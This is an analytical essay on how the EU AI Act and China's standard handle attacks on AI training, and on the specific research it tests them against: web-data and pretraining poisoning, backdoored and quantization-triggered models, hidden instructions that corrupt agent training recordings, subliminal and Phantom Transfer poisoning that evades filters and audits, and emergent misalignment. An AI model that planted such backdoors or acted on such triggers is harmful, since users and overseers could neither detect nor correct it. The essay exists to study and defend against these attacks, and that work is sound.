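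The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors and deal with any they find. This requirement has no pass mark, and the suggested assessment is a review of the developer's technical plans and inspection records. So the standard sets a measurable property for offensive or illegal answers, but only a process for hidden behaviour.

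### Intact files and honest models

Rules often require "integrity", which has two quite different meanings. *Integrity of data* means that nobody has altered the files, while *integrity of behaviour* means that the model has no hidden aims and does what it appears to do. The checksums and signed records that Banerjee and Aarne recommend protect integrity of data.

A bank could build an assistant to help customers compare loans. Suppose a manager has the team write 5,000 training conversations in which the assistant steers people towards the bank's own loans, unless their questions sound like an auditor's. The team records where every conversation came from, signs the files, trains the model and signs the weights. An inspector who checks every signature a year later will find them all valid, because nobody has changed the files. The data has perfect integrity even though training on it gave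 the model a hidden aim.

The same result could happen without a dishonest manager. Perhaps the people rating the assistant's answers during training preferred confident ones, and the answers about the bank's own loans happened to sound more confident. Reinforcement learning would then push the model in the same direction without anyone intending it. A rule about tampering would not cover this case because nobody tampered with anything.

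Conversely, a harmlessly resized photograph fails its checksum but may not change the model's behaviour at all. Intact files are still worth requiring because they rule out the swapped weights, and a good provenance record would show an investigator where the 5,000 conversations came from. But a legislator who writes that a model must "maintain its integrity" should specify whether that means its files or its behaviour, since a developer will naturally choose the one that a checksum can prove. It is much harder to say whether anyone can verify the integrity of a model's behaviour.

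### Why a property needs a threat model

A requirement that a system be "secure" means little until somebody specifies the attacker. The hospital's contract doesn't, so its supplier might reasonably ask whether the promise covers attacks by a nurse with permission to edit the guidelines folder, or by one of the supplier's own engineers.

Cryptographers worked out how to close this gap in the 1980s. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, defined what it means for an encrypted message to reveal nothing useful to an eavesdropper. Textbooks usually present one form of their definition as a game:

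1. The attacker receives the public key, which lets anyone encrypt messages, and may encrypt as many as they like.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, for example a vote for candidate A and a vote for candidate B.
3. A referee tosses a coin to pick one of them, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so the measure of success is how far the attacker can improve on that:

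advantage = | probability of a correct guess − 1/2 |

The scheme is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can gain more than a negligible advantage. The definition specifies that the attacker has the public key and limited computing power, and must not learn which message was encrypted. It doesn't mention any technique, but it rules out every scheme that always encrypts the same message in the same way, because the attacker could encrypt both votes and see which one matched. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to involve randomness, which explains the paper's title.

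But such a definition protects only against the attacker it describes. The attacker in the 1984 game gets no help with decryption. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher, a cryptographer at Bell Labs, described an attack on a message format then widely used to protect web connections. Some servers' responses revealed whether a decrypted message was in the correct format. An attacker who recorded somebody's encrypted message could send about a million altered versions of it, note which ones the server accepted, and gradually work out the original without the key.

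A scheme can meet the 1984 definition and still fail against an attacker who gets such replies. By the early 1990s, theorists had published stronger definitions that let the attacker submit messages for decryption, but the format in use did not meet them. A new version of the standard in 1998 added a format designed to resist such attacks. The old format remained in use for compatibility, and in 2017 researchers found that variants of Bleichenbacher's attack still worked against major websites.

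A property requirement for AI could follow the same pattern. For the road-sign company, it might read:

> An attacker who can add up to 500 photographs to the training set, and who knows how the company screens them, must not be able to make the model misread more than 1% of stop signs that carry a mark of the attacker's choice.

This invented clause covers wrong labels, subtly altered images and any other trick that 500 photographs allow. It also assumes an adaptive attacker. But it doesn't cover an intruder who swaps the weights or a contractor who changes the training settings, because neither needs to add a photograph. If the regulator hadn't thought of those attackers, the company could meet the requirement and still sell a compromised product.

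So a good property requirement still contains a list, but of the attacker's powers instead of techniques. That is an improvement, because one power can support many techniques and new powers probably appear less often than new techniques. New powers do still appear. For example, before companies trained agents on recorded practice runs, nobody had to consider an attacker who controlled the environment for those runs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly asks developers to state which attackers their security should stop.

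Cryptographers can often prove that anyone who broke a scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be infeasible. Nobody can offer a similar proof that a large neural network will read a stop sign correctly whatever marks someone puts on it. AI regulators can state requirements the way cryptographers do, but without the certainty that cryptographers sometimes have.

### The case for naming properties

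The best argument for property requirements is that they leave room for new defences. In 2024 NIST standardised a method of agreeing secret keys that should resist quantum computers. Its mathematics differs from that of the 1990s methods, but its designers aimed to meet essentially the same definition of security that theorists published in 1991. A law that required encryption to meet that definition would not have needed amendment, whereas one that required a particular 1990s method would now obstruct the move to the new one. The pipeline companies had a similar complaint, and an AI developer would too if a law still made it screen labels by hand after somebody had found a better way to catch poisoned photographs.

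Property requirements should also discourage box-ticking, because a company that has to answer for the result has a reason to look beyond any list. Healey cites Heath Tarbert, a former head of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, who argued that broad principles discourage companies from hunting for loopholes and draw senior managers into decisions they would otherwise leave to junior compliance staff. Tarbert added that regulators in different countries agree on principles more easily than on detailed rules, which matters for AI models sold worldwide.

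The evidence for this is thin. *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2017) found that the reasons for supporting performance-based rules "remain largely theoretical and conjectural" because researchers had done little to test them. Healey himself thinks companies under broad principles may still end up with checklists, though they will at least have designed their own.

Broad rules can also be unfair. The Pentagon once required its contractors to correct flaws "in a timely manner", wording it has since withdrawn. As Healey points out, a company could fix a flaw within a month and still be punished because the Pentagon thought a week was reasonable. One head of security told him that companies may not want specific rules but their security chiefs do, since a specific rule gives them something to point to if a prosecutor pursues them. Healey thinks broad principles suit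 industries such as finance, where companies have experienced staff and close supervision. A few AI laboratories may fit that description, but the ten-person company that screens job applicants does not.

For companies that do have the expertise, Healey suggests a way to make a broad duty more concrete. Netflix deliberately shuts down parts of its own network at random so that its engineers have to build systems that keep working. If a regulator asks such a company to prove it can recover from an outage, the company can show that it has already recovered from ten that day. An AI developer could try something similar by having one team plant harmless backdoors in test copies of a model and recording how many another team finds. The regulator would get a measured result without prescribing how to look for backdoors, though the result would cover only the kinds the first team thought to plant.

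## Attacks that enter by a route the rule did not mention

Article 15(5) names particular parts of the training pipeline, such as the training data set and pre-trained components. Since 2021 researchers have published several attacks that reach a model by other routes, which makes them a good test of the article's wording. Such an attack may fall under one of the five families the article names, under its general duty to resist "unauthorised third parties", or under neither. Many of the models in these studies would not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so in each example here a hypothetical company has built the model into software that screens job applicants, which would count. No court has interpreted the article yet, so some of the answers are arguable.

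### Web pages that change after collection

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) introduced the expired-domain attack and frontrunning in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Many earlier studies had assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. Carlini and colleagues asked how an attacker would gain that ability.

Researchers calculated that for $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images. They bought some domains themselves, served no images from them and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

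They then replaced 1,000 pictures in a private copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a particular picture 60% of the time, and made a safety filter treat a particular picture as indecent more than 90% of the time. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the dataset would have had about 40,000 pictures, but could have used only those with suitable captions, because the attacker cannot change the captions.

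The researchers estimated that an attacker using frontrunning could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the articles in the copies of English Wikipedia that developers download, and into 25% for one smaller edition. They made no edits themselves, and they expect that bans and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below those rates. They also searched two of the image datasets for domains whose owner and pictures had both changed, and found no sign that anyone had attacked them this way. Six datasets have since added checksums, but these can exclude many pictures. In one older collection, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online matched the originals.

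"Data poisoning" in the AI Act covers both attacks fairly well. The buyer of an expired domain can reasonably be said to manipulate the pictures a company downloads and trains on, even without touching the dataset itself, which in LAION's case is a list of web addresses and captions. A narrower rule could easily have missed this attack. If a rule from 2022 had told developers to vet everyone who could edit the dataset, a company could have obeyed it and still downloaded the poisoned pictures.

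The general duty covers the attack too, though a company might object that the attacker did nothing to its *system*, which did not exist when the web page changed. The Act's recital on cybersecurity, reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, largely disposes of that objection by giving data poisoning as an example of a cyberattack on an AI system. (Recitals explain a law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret it, but they impose no duties of their own.)

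### Practice runs in a hostile environment

Companies often train a small agent to imitate the recorded runs of a larger one, called the teacher. In October 2025, *Malice in Agentland* showed how an attacker could exploit this without access to the training data. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page or a tool's response. If the teacher follows the instruction, the recording shows it sending private data to the attacker's server, and the company then adds that recording to the training data.

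The researchers tried this in two simulated settings. In the first, agents handled customer service for a shop, and the attacker controlled a tool that appeared to keep compliance records. The attack poisoned 200 of the 4,000 recordings. In the second, agents browsed websites. AI models reviewed each run and discarded the poor ones, but 1,242 poisoned recordings still got into a set of 54,000.

After training on these recordings, the small agents leaked data in 100% of the shop tests and about 92% of the browsing tests when they met the same hidden instruction. Before any fine-tuning, they had followed it in 17% and 41% of tests respectively. The instruction itself was the trigger, so the training worsened a weakness the agents already had. Part of the rise may also reflect greater skill, since a more capable agent is better at carrying out any instruction, good or bad. The browsing agent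 completed fewer than 1% of its ordinary tasks before fine-tuning and about 16% afterwards.

The attack can work even if the attacker rarely succeeds against the teacher. When the researchers put bad recordings directly into the shop dataset, 40 had no effect, but 100 gave a 97% attack success rate. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples. The researchers expect that reinforcement learning would not remove the behaviour, because the agents still complete their tasks and would earn the reward, but they did not test this.

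Whether the Act's "data poisoning" covers the attack depends on the attacker's aim, because the Act refers to attacks "trying to manipulate the training data set". That wording fits someone who hides the instruction in order to corrupt the recordings, but not a thief who hides it to steal from any agent that comes across it, even though the recordings and the agent trained on them would be the same in both cases. The Act's category of "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" fits what happened to the teacher, but the teacher is not the product the company sells.

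The general duty avoids these difficulties. Once the small agent is on the market, an outsider can alter its outputs by showing it the hidden instruction, and the duty applies regardless of how the agent acquired that weakness.

### Models that turn harmful when compressed

Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that the model is smaller and runs on cheaper hardware. If every weight were rounded to the nearest whole number, for example, weights of 1.6 and 2.4 would both become 2. Many full-size models therefore become the same quantised model, so an attacker can look for one that behaves well at full size but misbehaves once quantised.

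*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that compressing a model could trigger general inaccuracy, a specific mistake or a backdoor. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), by Egashira and colleagues, applied the idea to large language models. The attacker publishes a well-behaved model on a public model-sharing site and waits for people to compress it with widely used methods. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026) assumes the same attacker, who cannot control the model once it is online, and tries to improve the training that makes the original and compressed versions behave differently.

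Tests on the full-size model can miss the problem because that model behaves well, so a company that wants to be safe has to test the version it ships. The 2021 researchers warned that most methods for finding backdoors had been developed for full-size models.

The Act defines model poisoning as manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training". This covers a company that downloads the model, trains it further on job applications and then compresses it. But a company that only compresses the model before shipping it has done no training, so the definition, read literally, does not apply. "Data poisoning" does not apply either, because the attacker chose the data for their own training run and never touched the company's. The remaining item is "model flaws", whose meaning Nolte and colleagues could not determine. It seems unlikely that lawmakers meant the same malicious file to count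 as model poisoning for one buyer and not for another, and a court might well read the definition broadly.

The general duty covers the attack if the company compresses the model. If a customer compresses it after buying the software, the harmful behaviour appears in a version that the company never sold. The customer could point to Article 15(1), which, on the European Commission's page, requires systems to perform consistently "throughout their lifecycle". The company could reply that the customer changed the product. It could avoid this dispute by stating in its instructions which kinds of compression it has tested.

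### Ready-made models and edited weights

The words "used in training" also make it hard for the rule to cover a much simpler attack, in which somebody publishes a model with a backdoor and a company uses it unchanged. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn in *Trained to betray* (Microsoft security blog, November 2026) that poisoned datasets and models can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

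In *Kerkoporta*, published the same month, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) at Northeastern University and Microsoft fine-tuned two freely available models so that a trigger in something the agent read would make it run a harmful command. They tested the models in three coding tools, with commands that stole data, altered files or disrupted the user's work. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The poisoned fine-tuning made the models worse at coding, but a short round of reinforcement learning restored most or all of the lost skill without removing the backdoor. Some of the poisoned models beat the clean ones on standard tests, so a company that picked its model by test scores could choose a poisoned one.

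Other definitions of model poisoning would cover these models. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026) defines it as embedding a hidden behaviour in the weights "during training", regardless of who does the training. But in November, Microsoft researchers published an attack that can fall outside that definition too.

The new attack, called Lazarus, uses neurons (units in a neural network) that have almost no effect on ordinary answers. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) rewrote a handful of these neurons to stay inactive until a trigger appears and then force the model to issue a short command. One version of the method calculates the new weights directly, with no training. A second version then adjusts only the edited weights. Using the second version and 23 example runs, the researchers changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons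 in one layer of a model with eight billion parameters. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, and the command never appeared in the ordinary runs they tested.

The paper's summary overstates the results by calling two larger models "equally vulnerable". On one of them, the attack succeeded 51% of the time with 23 example runs and 84% of the time with about 2,400. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea on its own in February 2026. Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026).

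If an intruder gains access to the applicant-screening company's finished model, for example through a stolen account, and changes its stored weights, nobody has manipulated training data or a component used in training. "Model flaws" might still cover the attack. The draft European standard would cover it for companies that follow the standard, since its definition of model poisoning includes changes to a model's parameters. The Act's general duty fairly clearly applies, because the intruder is an outsider who has altered what the system does.

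### Insiders and the "unauthorised third party"

Zeng and colleagues also worry about employees who can already change the weights. Whether such an employee is "unauthorised" is debatable, as it is for the contractor who labels photographs. It is also unclear whether an employee can be a "third party".

The AI Act doesn't define "third party". The EU's data protection law does, and its definition excludes staff who are authorised to handle data under their employer's direct authority. But official guidance on that law treats an employee who accesses data without authorisation, for their own purposes, as a third party. If a court took the same approach to the AI Act, a clerk who changed a model's weights with a colleague's password would probably be a third party under Article 15(5), but it is less clear whether an engineer who misused their own password would be.

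The recital on cybersecurity uses a different phrase, "malicious third parties". An engineer with every permission can still be malicious, but it is unclear whether the engineer is a third party. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, reads Article 15 as covering deliberate interference by "users or third parties". That includes customers who attack the product they have bought, but it doesn't clearly include staff.

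Many of the usual precautions against insiders concern how a company is run, such as background checks or a rule that two people must approve a change. Article 15(4), on errors and faults, requires "technical and organisational measures", while Article 15(5), on attacks, mentions only "technical solutions". The gap is manageable because a company can build two-person approval into its software, but the paragraph on attacks doesn't mention vetting staff.

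Research on attacks can also miss a route. Carlini and colleagues assume that the people who compile datasets and write download tools are honest. The checksums they propose would not protect against someone who compiled a dataset and published a list of poisoned pictures with a correct checksum for each one.

A property requirement could avoid the problem by describing what people can do instead of who they are. It could require, for example, that no one be able to change the released weights without a second person's approval, whether or not they work for the company. That would cover the engineer, the clerk and an intruder with one stolen password. It would not stop a company whose managers had agreed to plant the backdoor, and neither does the Act's general duty.

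### Harm without an attacker

A model can also go badly wrong when nobody is trying to harm it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, saying for example that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect largely disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the insecure code alone did not cause it.

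Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is broad but uneven. They tried different training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the model the narrow task just as well without the wider change in behaviour. This suggests that a developer who accidentally trains on bad examples cannot count on a gentler schedule to limit the damage.

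The general duty in Article 15(5) does not cover such an accident, because no third party has attempted anything. If a rival had planted the same 6,000 examples, the case would be ordinary data poisoning. Nolte and colleagues would limit "model flaws", which might otherwise cover the accident, to flaws that an attacker can exploit. Article 15(4) fits better because it requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults "within the system". But a company could argue that the training worked as designed and that the model learned more from the examples than anyone intended. The Act's separate duty to manage foreseeable risks may also apply, now that the effect is well known.

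A rule about the model's behaviour does not need to name the route an attack takes. The 90% pass mark in China's standard applies whether the bad answers come from an attack, a careless contractor or an odd side effect of training.

### Which wording left the most gaps

The table gives the most natural reading of Article 15(5) for each case and marks those that a lawyer could reasonably dispute.

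| Case | The five named families | The general duty |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits | Yes (data poisoning) | Yes |
| Hidden instructions where a teacher agent practises | Arguable (data poisoning) | Yes |
| Downloaded model that turns harmful when the company compresses it | Arguable (model flaws) | Yes |
| Downloaded model with a backdoor, used as it is | Arguable (model flaws) | Yes |
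| Neurons edited by an intruder | Arguable (model flaws) | Yes |
| Neurons edited by an employee | Arguable (model flaws) | Arguable |
| Backdoor planted by the company itself | No | No |
| Emergent misalignment with no attacker | Arguable (model flaws) | No |

Rules that named techniques would have left the most gaps. A 2023 rule that named the expired-domain technique would have covered half of the first row and nothing below it. A longer list would have done better, since researchers had described compression attacks by 2021 and hidden instructions were a familiar problem by 2025. But security catalogues treat hidden instructions mainly as an attack on running systems, so the list's writer would have had to foresee that they could also corrupt training. The comparison is somewhat biased against naming techniques, since most of these cases were included because they were new. A list of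 techniques would do better on a sample of everyday attacks.

The attack families named in the Act clearly cover one of the eight cases. They arguably cover six more, but five of those depend on "model flaws", the vaguest term on the list.

The general duty clearly covers five cases, and its gaps all come from the words "unauthorised third parties". But it gives a developer much less help than a rule that names the attack. A rule that named the compression attack would prompt the applicant-screening company to test the compressed version of its model, while the general duty would not.

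Lawmakers could easily close some of the gaps in the list. If they deleted "used in training" from the Act's description of model poisoning, the description would cover the downloaded models in the third and fourth rows, whether or not the company trained them further.

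## Attacks that defeat the safeguards a rule prescribes

A rule can name the right attack and still fail because the defence it prescribes does not stop that attack. The AI Act names "data poisoning". Suppose a regulator went further and required developers to filter their training data, then train on clean data, and keep contamination below a fixed limit. The company that screens job applicants could do all of this and still sell a poisoned product. Researchers have recently defeated each of these measures, though mostly in small models and with behaviour that few real attackers would bother to plant.

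### Poison that a filter cannot see

A data filter works only if something sets the bad examples apart. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from examples that contain no visible sign of it, which they called *subliminal learning*. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers told a language model, the *teacher*, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a *student*, another copy of the same model, on the rest. The student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Teachers that had learned to misbehave also passed on their misbehaviour through numbers.

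Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's weights towards the teacher's (summarised in Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*).

A toy model with two weights, both 0 at first, shows how. It answers a question by multiplying each weight by a number in the question and adding the results. Training the teacher to love owls changed its weights to 1 and 2, while the student's are still 0. A question about arithmetic contains the numbers (1, 1), so the teacher answers 3 and the student answers 0. One small training step towards 3 raises both of the student's weights to, say, 0.3. A question about owls contains the numbers (0, 1), so the student's answer to it rises from 0 to 0.3. That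 is closer to the teacher's answer of 2, although the student has never trained on a question about owls. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the effect in practice.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary English too. Their teacher, a small OpenAI model, was told to love a particular animal and then paraphrased sentences about unrelated subjects, such as software updates. A second model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Compared with students of a neutral teacher, the students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points and for eagles by 11. Their preference for elephants and wolves rose by only two or three points, and owls showed no clear effect. The dolphin result was almost as strong, at 18 points, when the original sentences insulted dolphins, so a filter for praise of dolphins would have found nothing to remove.

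In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) showed that a student model can acquire a judge model's hidden preference without training on any text from a teacher. The student trained only on its own outputs, which the judge had scored. Filtering text from outside the company would not prevent this, because the student trains on no outside text.

These effects are fragile, though. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) got subliminal learning only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. It disappeared when they trained all the weights, and generally also when the standing instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. The teacher and student usually have to be the same model. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), students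 trained on a different model's numbers did not come to prefer that model's favourite animal, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from a judge built on another model. So an attacker would need to know which model the company was going to train, and roughly how.

### Phantom Transfer

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) describes an attack that does not need a shared model. The attacker instructs a teacher model, either Google's Gemma 3 or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to love a target and to keep its answers short. The teacher then answers everyday prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000. The four main targets were Catholicism, Joseph Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom.

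The researchers then removed every answer that matched a long list of words linked to the target. An AI reviewer that had been told about the attack scored each remaining answer three times, and the researchers discarded any in which it detected even slight favour towards the target. The remaining data looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. In one example from the pro-UK set, the answer to a question about what an API is was "A software intermediary."

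Students that trained on this data were asked 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". Across 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, they named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean datasets. The attack worked even when Gemma 3 wrote the data and GPT-4.1 trained on it. Results varied widely by target and student. In further tests with Reagan as the target, a Qwen model named him 96% of the time and a newer Gemma model only 6%.

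Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data, including random removal of a tenth of the examples, which served only as a comparison. They first checked that the main filters worked on older attacks. Both the word filter and the AI reviewer caught every example that carried the trigger word from an earlier backdoor study. In another test, a reviewer given the code found all 1,035 examples with answers hidden in their wording and flagged none of the ordinary ones.

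No filter in the main tests against Phantom Transfer flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same share that the filters wrongly flagged in clean data. The table gives average results for the six defences that the researchers tried on all four main students and all four targets.

| What the defender did to the data | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Removed 10% of examples at random | 56% |
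| Removed examples with unusually frequent words | 52% |
| Did the same, using a clean version of the dataset for comparison | 53% |
| Had an AI reviewer look for suspicious themes | 53% |
| Gave the reviewer a full description of the attack and target | 48% |
| Had another AI model paraphrase every answer | 36% |

The researchers tried the other five defences on one student, GPT-4.1 Mini. Four of them turn each example into a list of numbers and look for clusters or outliers. Attack success rates under these four were still 30% to 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on thousands of labelled examples of the actual poison, which no real defender would have. It stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the other three attacks still had success rates of 34% to 56%.

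Nobody yet knows how the attack works. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn the same associations between styles of wording and particular subjects, so one model can pick up hints in text written by another. Some hints are visible, such as "Oh, love, how dreadful" in the pro-UK data, which the informed reviewer flagged. Gisler and colleagues noted that such associations had survived filtering in an earlier version of the work and thought a detector might be able to find them. But removing the flagged answers barely weakened the attack, so whatever carries the preference is probably spread thinly across the remaining answers.

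The experiments do not rule out effective filters. In most of the tests, every example was poisoned, and the researchers did not check whether human reviewers would notice anything. They fine-tuned the open models with LoRA, and OpenAI does not disclose its fine-tuning method. It is therefore unclear whether Phantom Transfer survives full fine-tuning, which eliminated ordinary subliminal learning in tests by Nief and colleagues.

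### Auditing the model instead

If filters cannot find the poison in the data, a rule could require developers to look for its effects in the trained model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on models that had learned to favour Reagan.

The most elaborate audit was Petri, in which one AI model questions the model being tested and another grades the conversation. Poisoned and clean models scored about the same. Asking the model about its favourite thing or its loyalties worked better. An AI judge concluded that "something is off" in every evaluation of a poisoned model and in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. In the third kind of audit, the auditor begins the model's reply with words such as "My loyalty is to" and lets the model finish. This raised suspicion in 60% of evaluations of one poisoned model and in every evaluation of another, but also in 40% of evaluations of the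 clean model.

The simple questions are less useful than their 100% detection rate suggests. The judge's explanations mentioned Reagan in 40% of evaluations for one poisoned model, 30% for another and none for the other two, so a company would usually learn that something was wrong without learning what. It would also have to investigate many clean models. A question about loyalty suits an attack that plants a loyalty, but it might do much worse against one that planted a flaw in the model's code.

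The audits did worse against a backdoor. The researchers trained four models to favour Catholicism mainly when the user mentioned Reagan, so an auditor would have had to mention him by chance to trigger the backdoor. The simple questions raised suspicion in 80% of evaluations for one model, but in at most 20% for the other three, compared with 10% for a clean model. The judge never identified the problem as a backdoor from the answers.

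Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the weights instead. They fine-tune the same base model separately on several datasets from one teacher and compare how the weights change. Each task changes the weights differently, but a hidden trait should shift them in roughly the same direction every time. The method recovered animal preferences without the researchers specifying what to look for, and removing the shared direction suppressed those preferences with almost no loss of skill. The method has not been tested on Phantom Transfer, and it needs several varied datasets from the same teacher. A rule that prescribed a data filter would give companies no legal reason to try it.

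### Clean training after the poison

Pretraining data is the easiest training data for outsiders to poison, so companies might hope that later training on clean data undoes the damage. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026) tests whether it does.

They pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens (fragments of text) from the web, of which 0.1% were poisoned. All the later training was clean. It consisted of supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. This produced agents that carry out requests by issuing commands on users' computers.

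The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. In the most effective version, the trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. Staff at that company might type such a path while working, so the attacker would not need to plant a trigger after training. The table shows the results for this version, averaged over three training runs.

| Model size (parameters) | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts after reinforcement learning |
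|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 50.9% |

In the middle three columns, including the 92.7%, a request counts as a success for the attacker if *any* of 32 attempts at it produced the malicious command. The last column gives the share of all individual attempts that did. The researchers prefer the first measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but a user who makes one such request of the largest model has a roughly even chance of getting the malicious command, not a 92.7% chance. The choice of measure could also determine whether a model complies with a rule. If a regulator capped the attack success rate at 5%, the smallest model would pass when measured on single attempts and fail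 when measured on any of 32.

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Three runs of the same recipe on the middle model gave final rates of 24% to 84%, so a developer who tested only one could be misled.

Clean fine-tuning made the backdoor more effective. The 4-billion-parameter model produced the command for 30% of requests after pretraining and 92% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers explain that the model first had to learn the format in which agents respond. Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor, because the poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones and never produced the command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

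The attack's success also depends on how the attacker words the poison. The successful documents stated the link between the trigger and the command as fact, for example in a note about a software change. When the documents showed sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger, the final rate for the largest model was only 3.2%. The researchers suggest that clean training can overwrite a learned response but does not correct a false belief. A regulator who had tested clean training only against the sample conversations might have concluded that it worked.

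Four months earlier, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) had reported a more encouraging result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so that a trigger phrase made the models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, using either preference optimisation or reinforcement learning with a reward model, then reduced that rate to nearly zero.

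The likeliest reason for the difference is what the clean data taught. Sanderson and colleagues used preference data about harmless behaviour, which bears directly on a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The October researchers used similar preference data, but their backdoor ran a command, and nothing in the clean data told the model that the file path did not call for it. The two studies also differ in other ways:

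- The October attack poisoned pretraining, with roughly half a million documents, while the June attack added at most a few hundred examples to fine-tuning.
- The successful October documents stated a rule, while the June examples showed the model what to say.
- The October researchers counted any success in 32 attempts, though even their rate for single attempts was far above zero.

No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so nobody can say how much each contributes.

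Sanderson and colleagues argue that clean training only deactivates a backdoor. When they poisoned the preference data as well, the attack succeeded again. With reinforcement learning, neither the poisoned fine-tuning data nor the poisoned reward model had much effect alone, but together they worked on all but the smallest model. In a three-stage test, however, clean preference optimisation in the second stage suppressed the backdoor so thoroughly that a poisoned reward model could not reactivate it. Clean training can therefore be a good defence against some backdoors, provided the data is clean, but a company that relies on a filter to establish that is still vulnerable to any poisoned data the filter misses.

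### Limits on the amount of poison

A regulator might accept that some poisoned data will get through and limit the amount, as China's standard does for objectionable training data. But the regulator would have to choose a unit for the limit, and research findings conflict on which unit matters.

Souly and colleagues found that the success of a poisoning attack depends mainly on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. They trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, even when the researchers increased the clean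 examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

Phantom Transfer's success depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. Draganov and colleagues found that 2,000 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000, which is 40% in both cases. One possible reason is that the attack instills a general preference, which every ordinary answer may dilute, whereas ordinary data rarely contains a backdoor's trigger and so does nothing to weaken the response to it.

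Suppose one regulator limits poison to 1% of the training data and another limits it to 200 documents. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens each, and their largest model trained on 260 billion:

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The 1% limit would allow about 6,000 times that much. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on just 400 examples, 160 of them from a Phantom Transfer attack.

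| Case | Share poisoned | 1% limit | Limit of 200 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 documents in the pretraining data of a 13-billion-parameter model | 0.00016% | Allowed | Forbidden |
| 160 examples in a fine-tuning set of 400 | 40% | Forbidden | Allowed |

The second case is an extrapolation, because the smallest dataset in that experiment had 5,000 examples. But a looser limit would have the same problem at sizes the researchers tested. A limit of 3,000 poisoned examples would forbid 4,000 in a dataset of 10,000 but allow 2,000 in a dataset of 5,000, which worked about as well.

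Lowering the percentage doesn't solve the problem either. A limit of 0.001% would catch the 250 documents in the smallest model's data, where they made up 0.0035%, but miss them in the largest model's. A fixed percentage allows more such documents as datasets grow, so it would be weakest for the biggest models.

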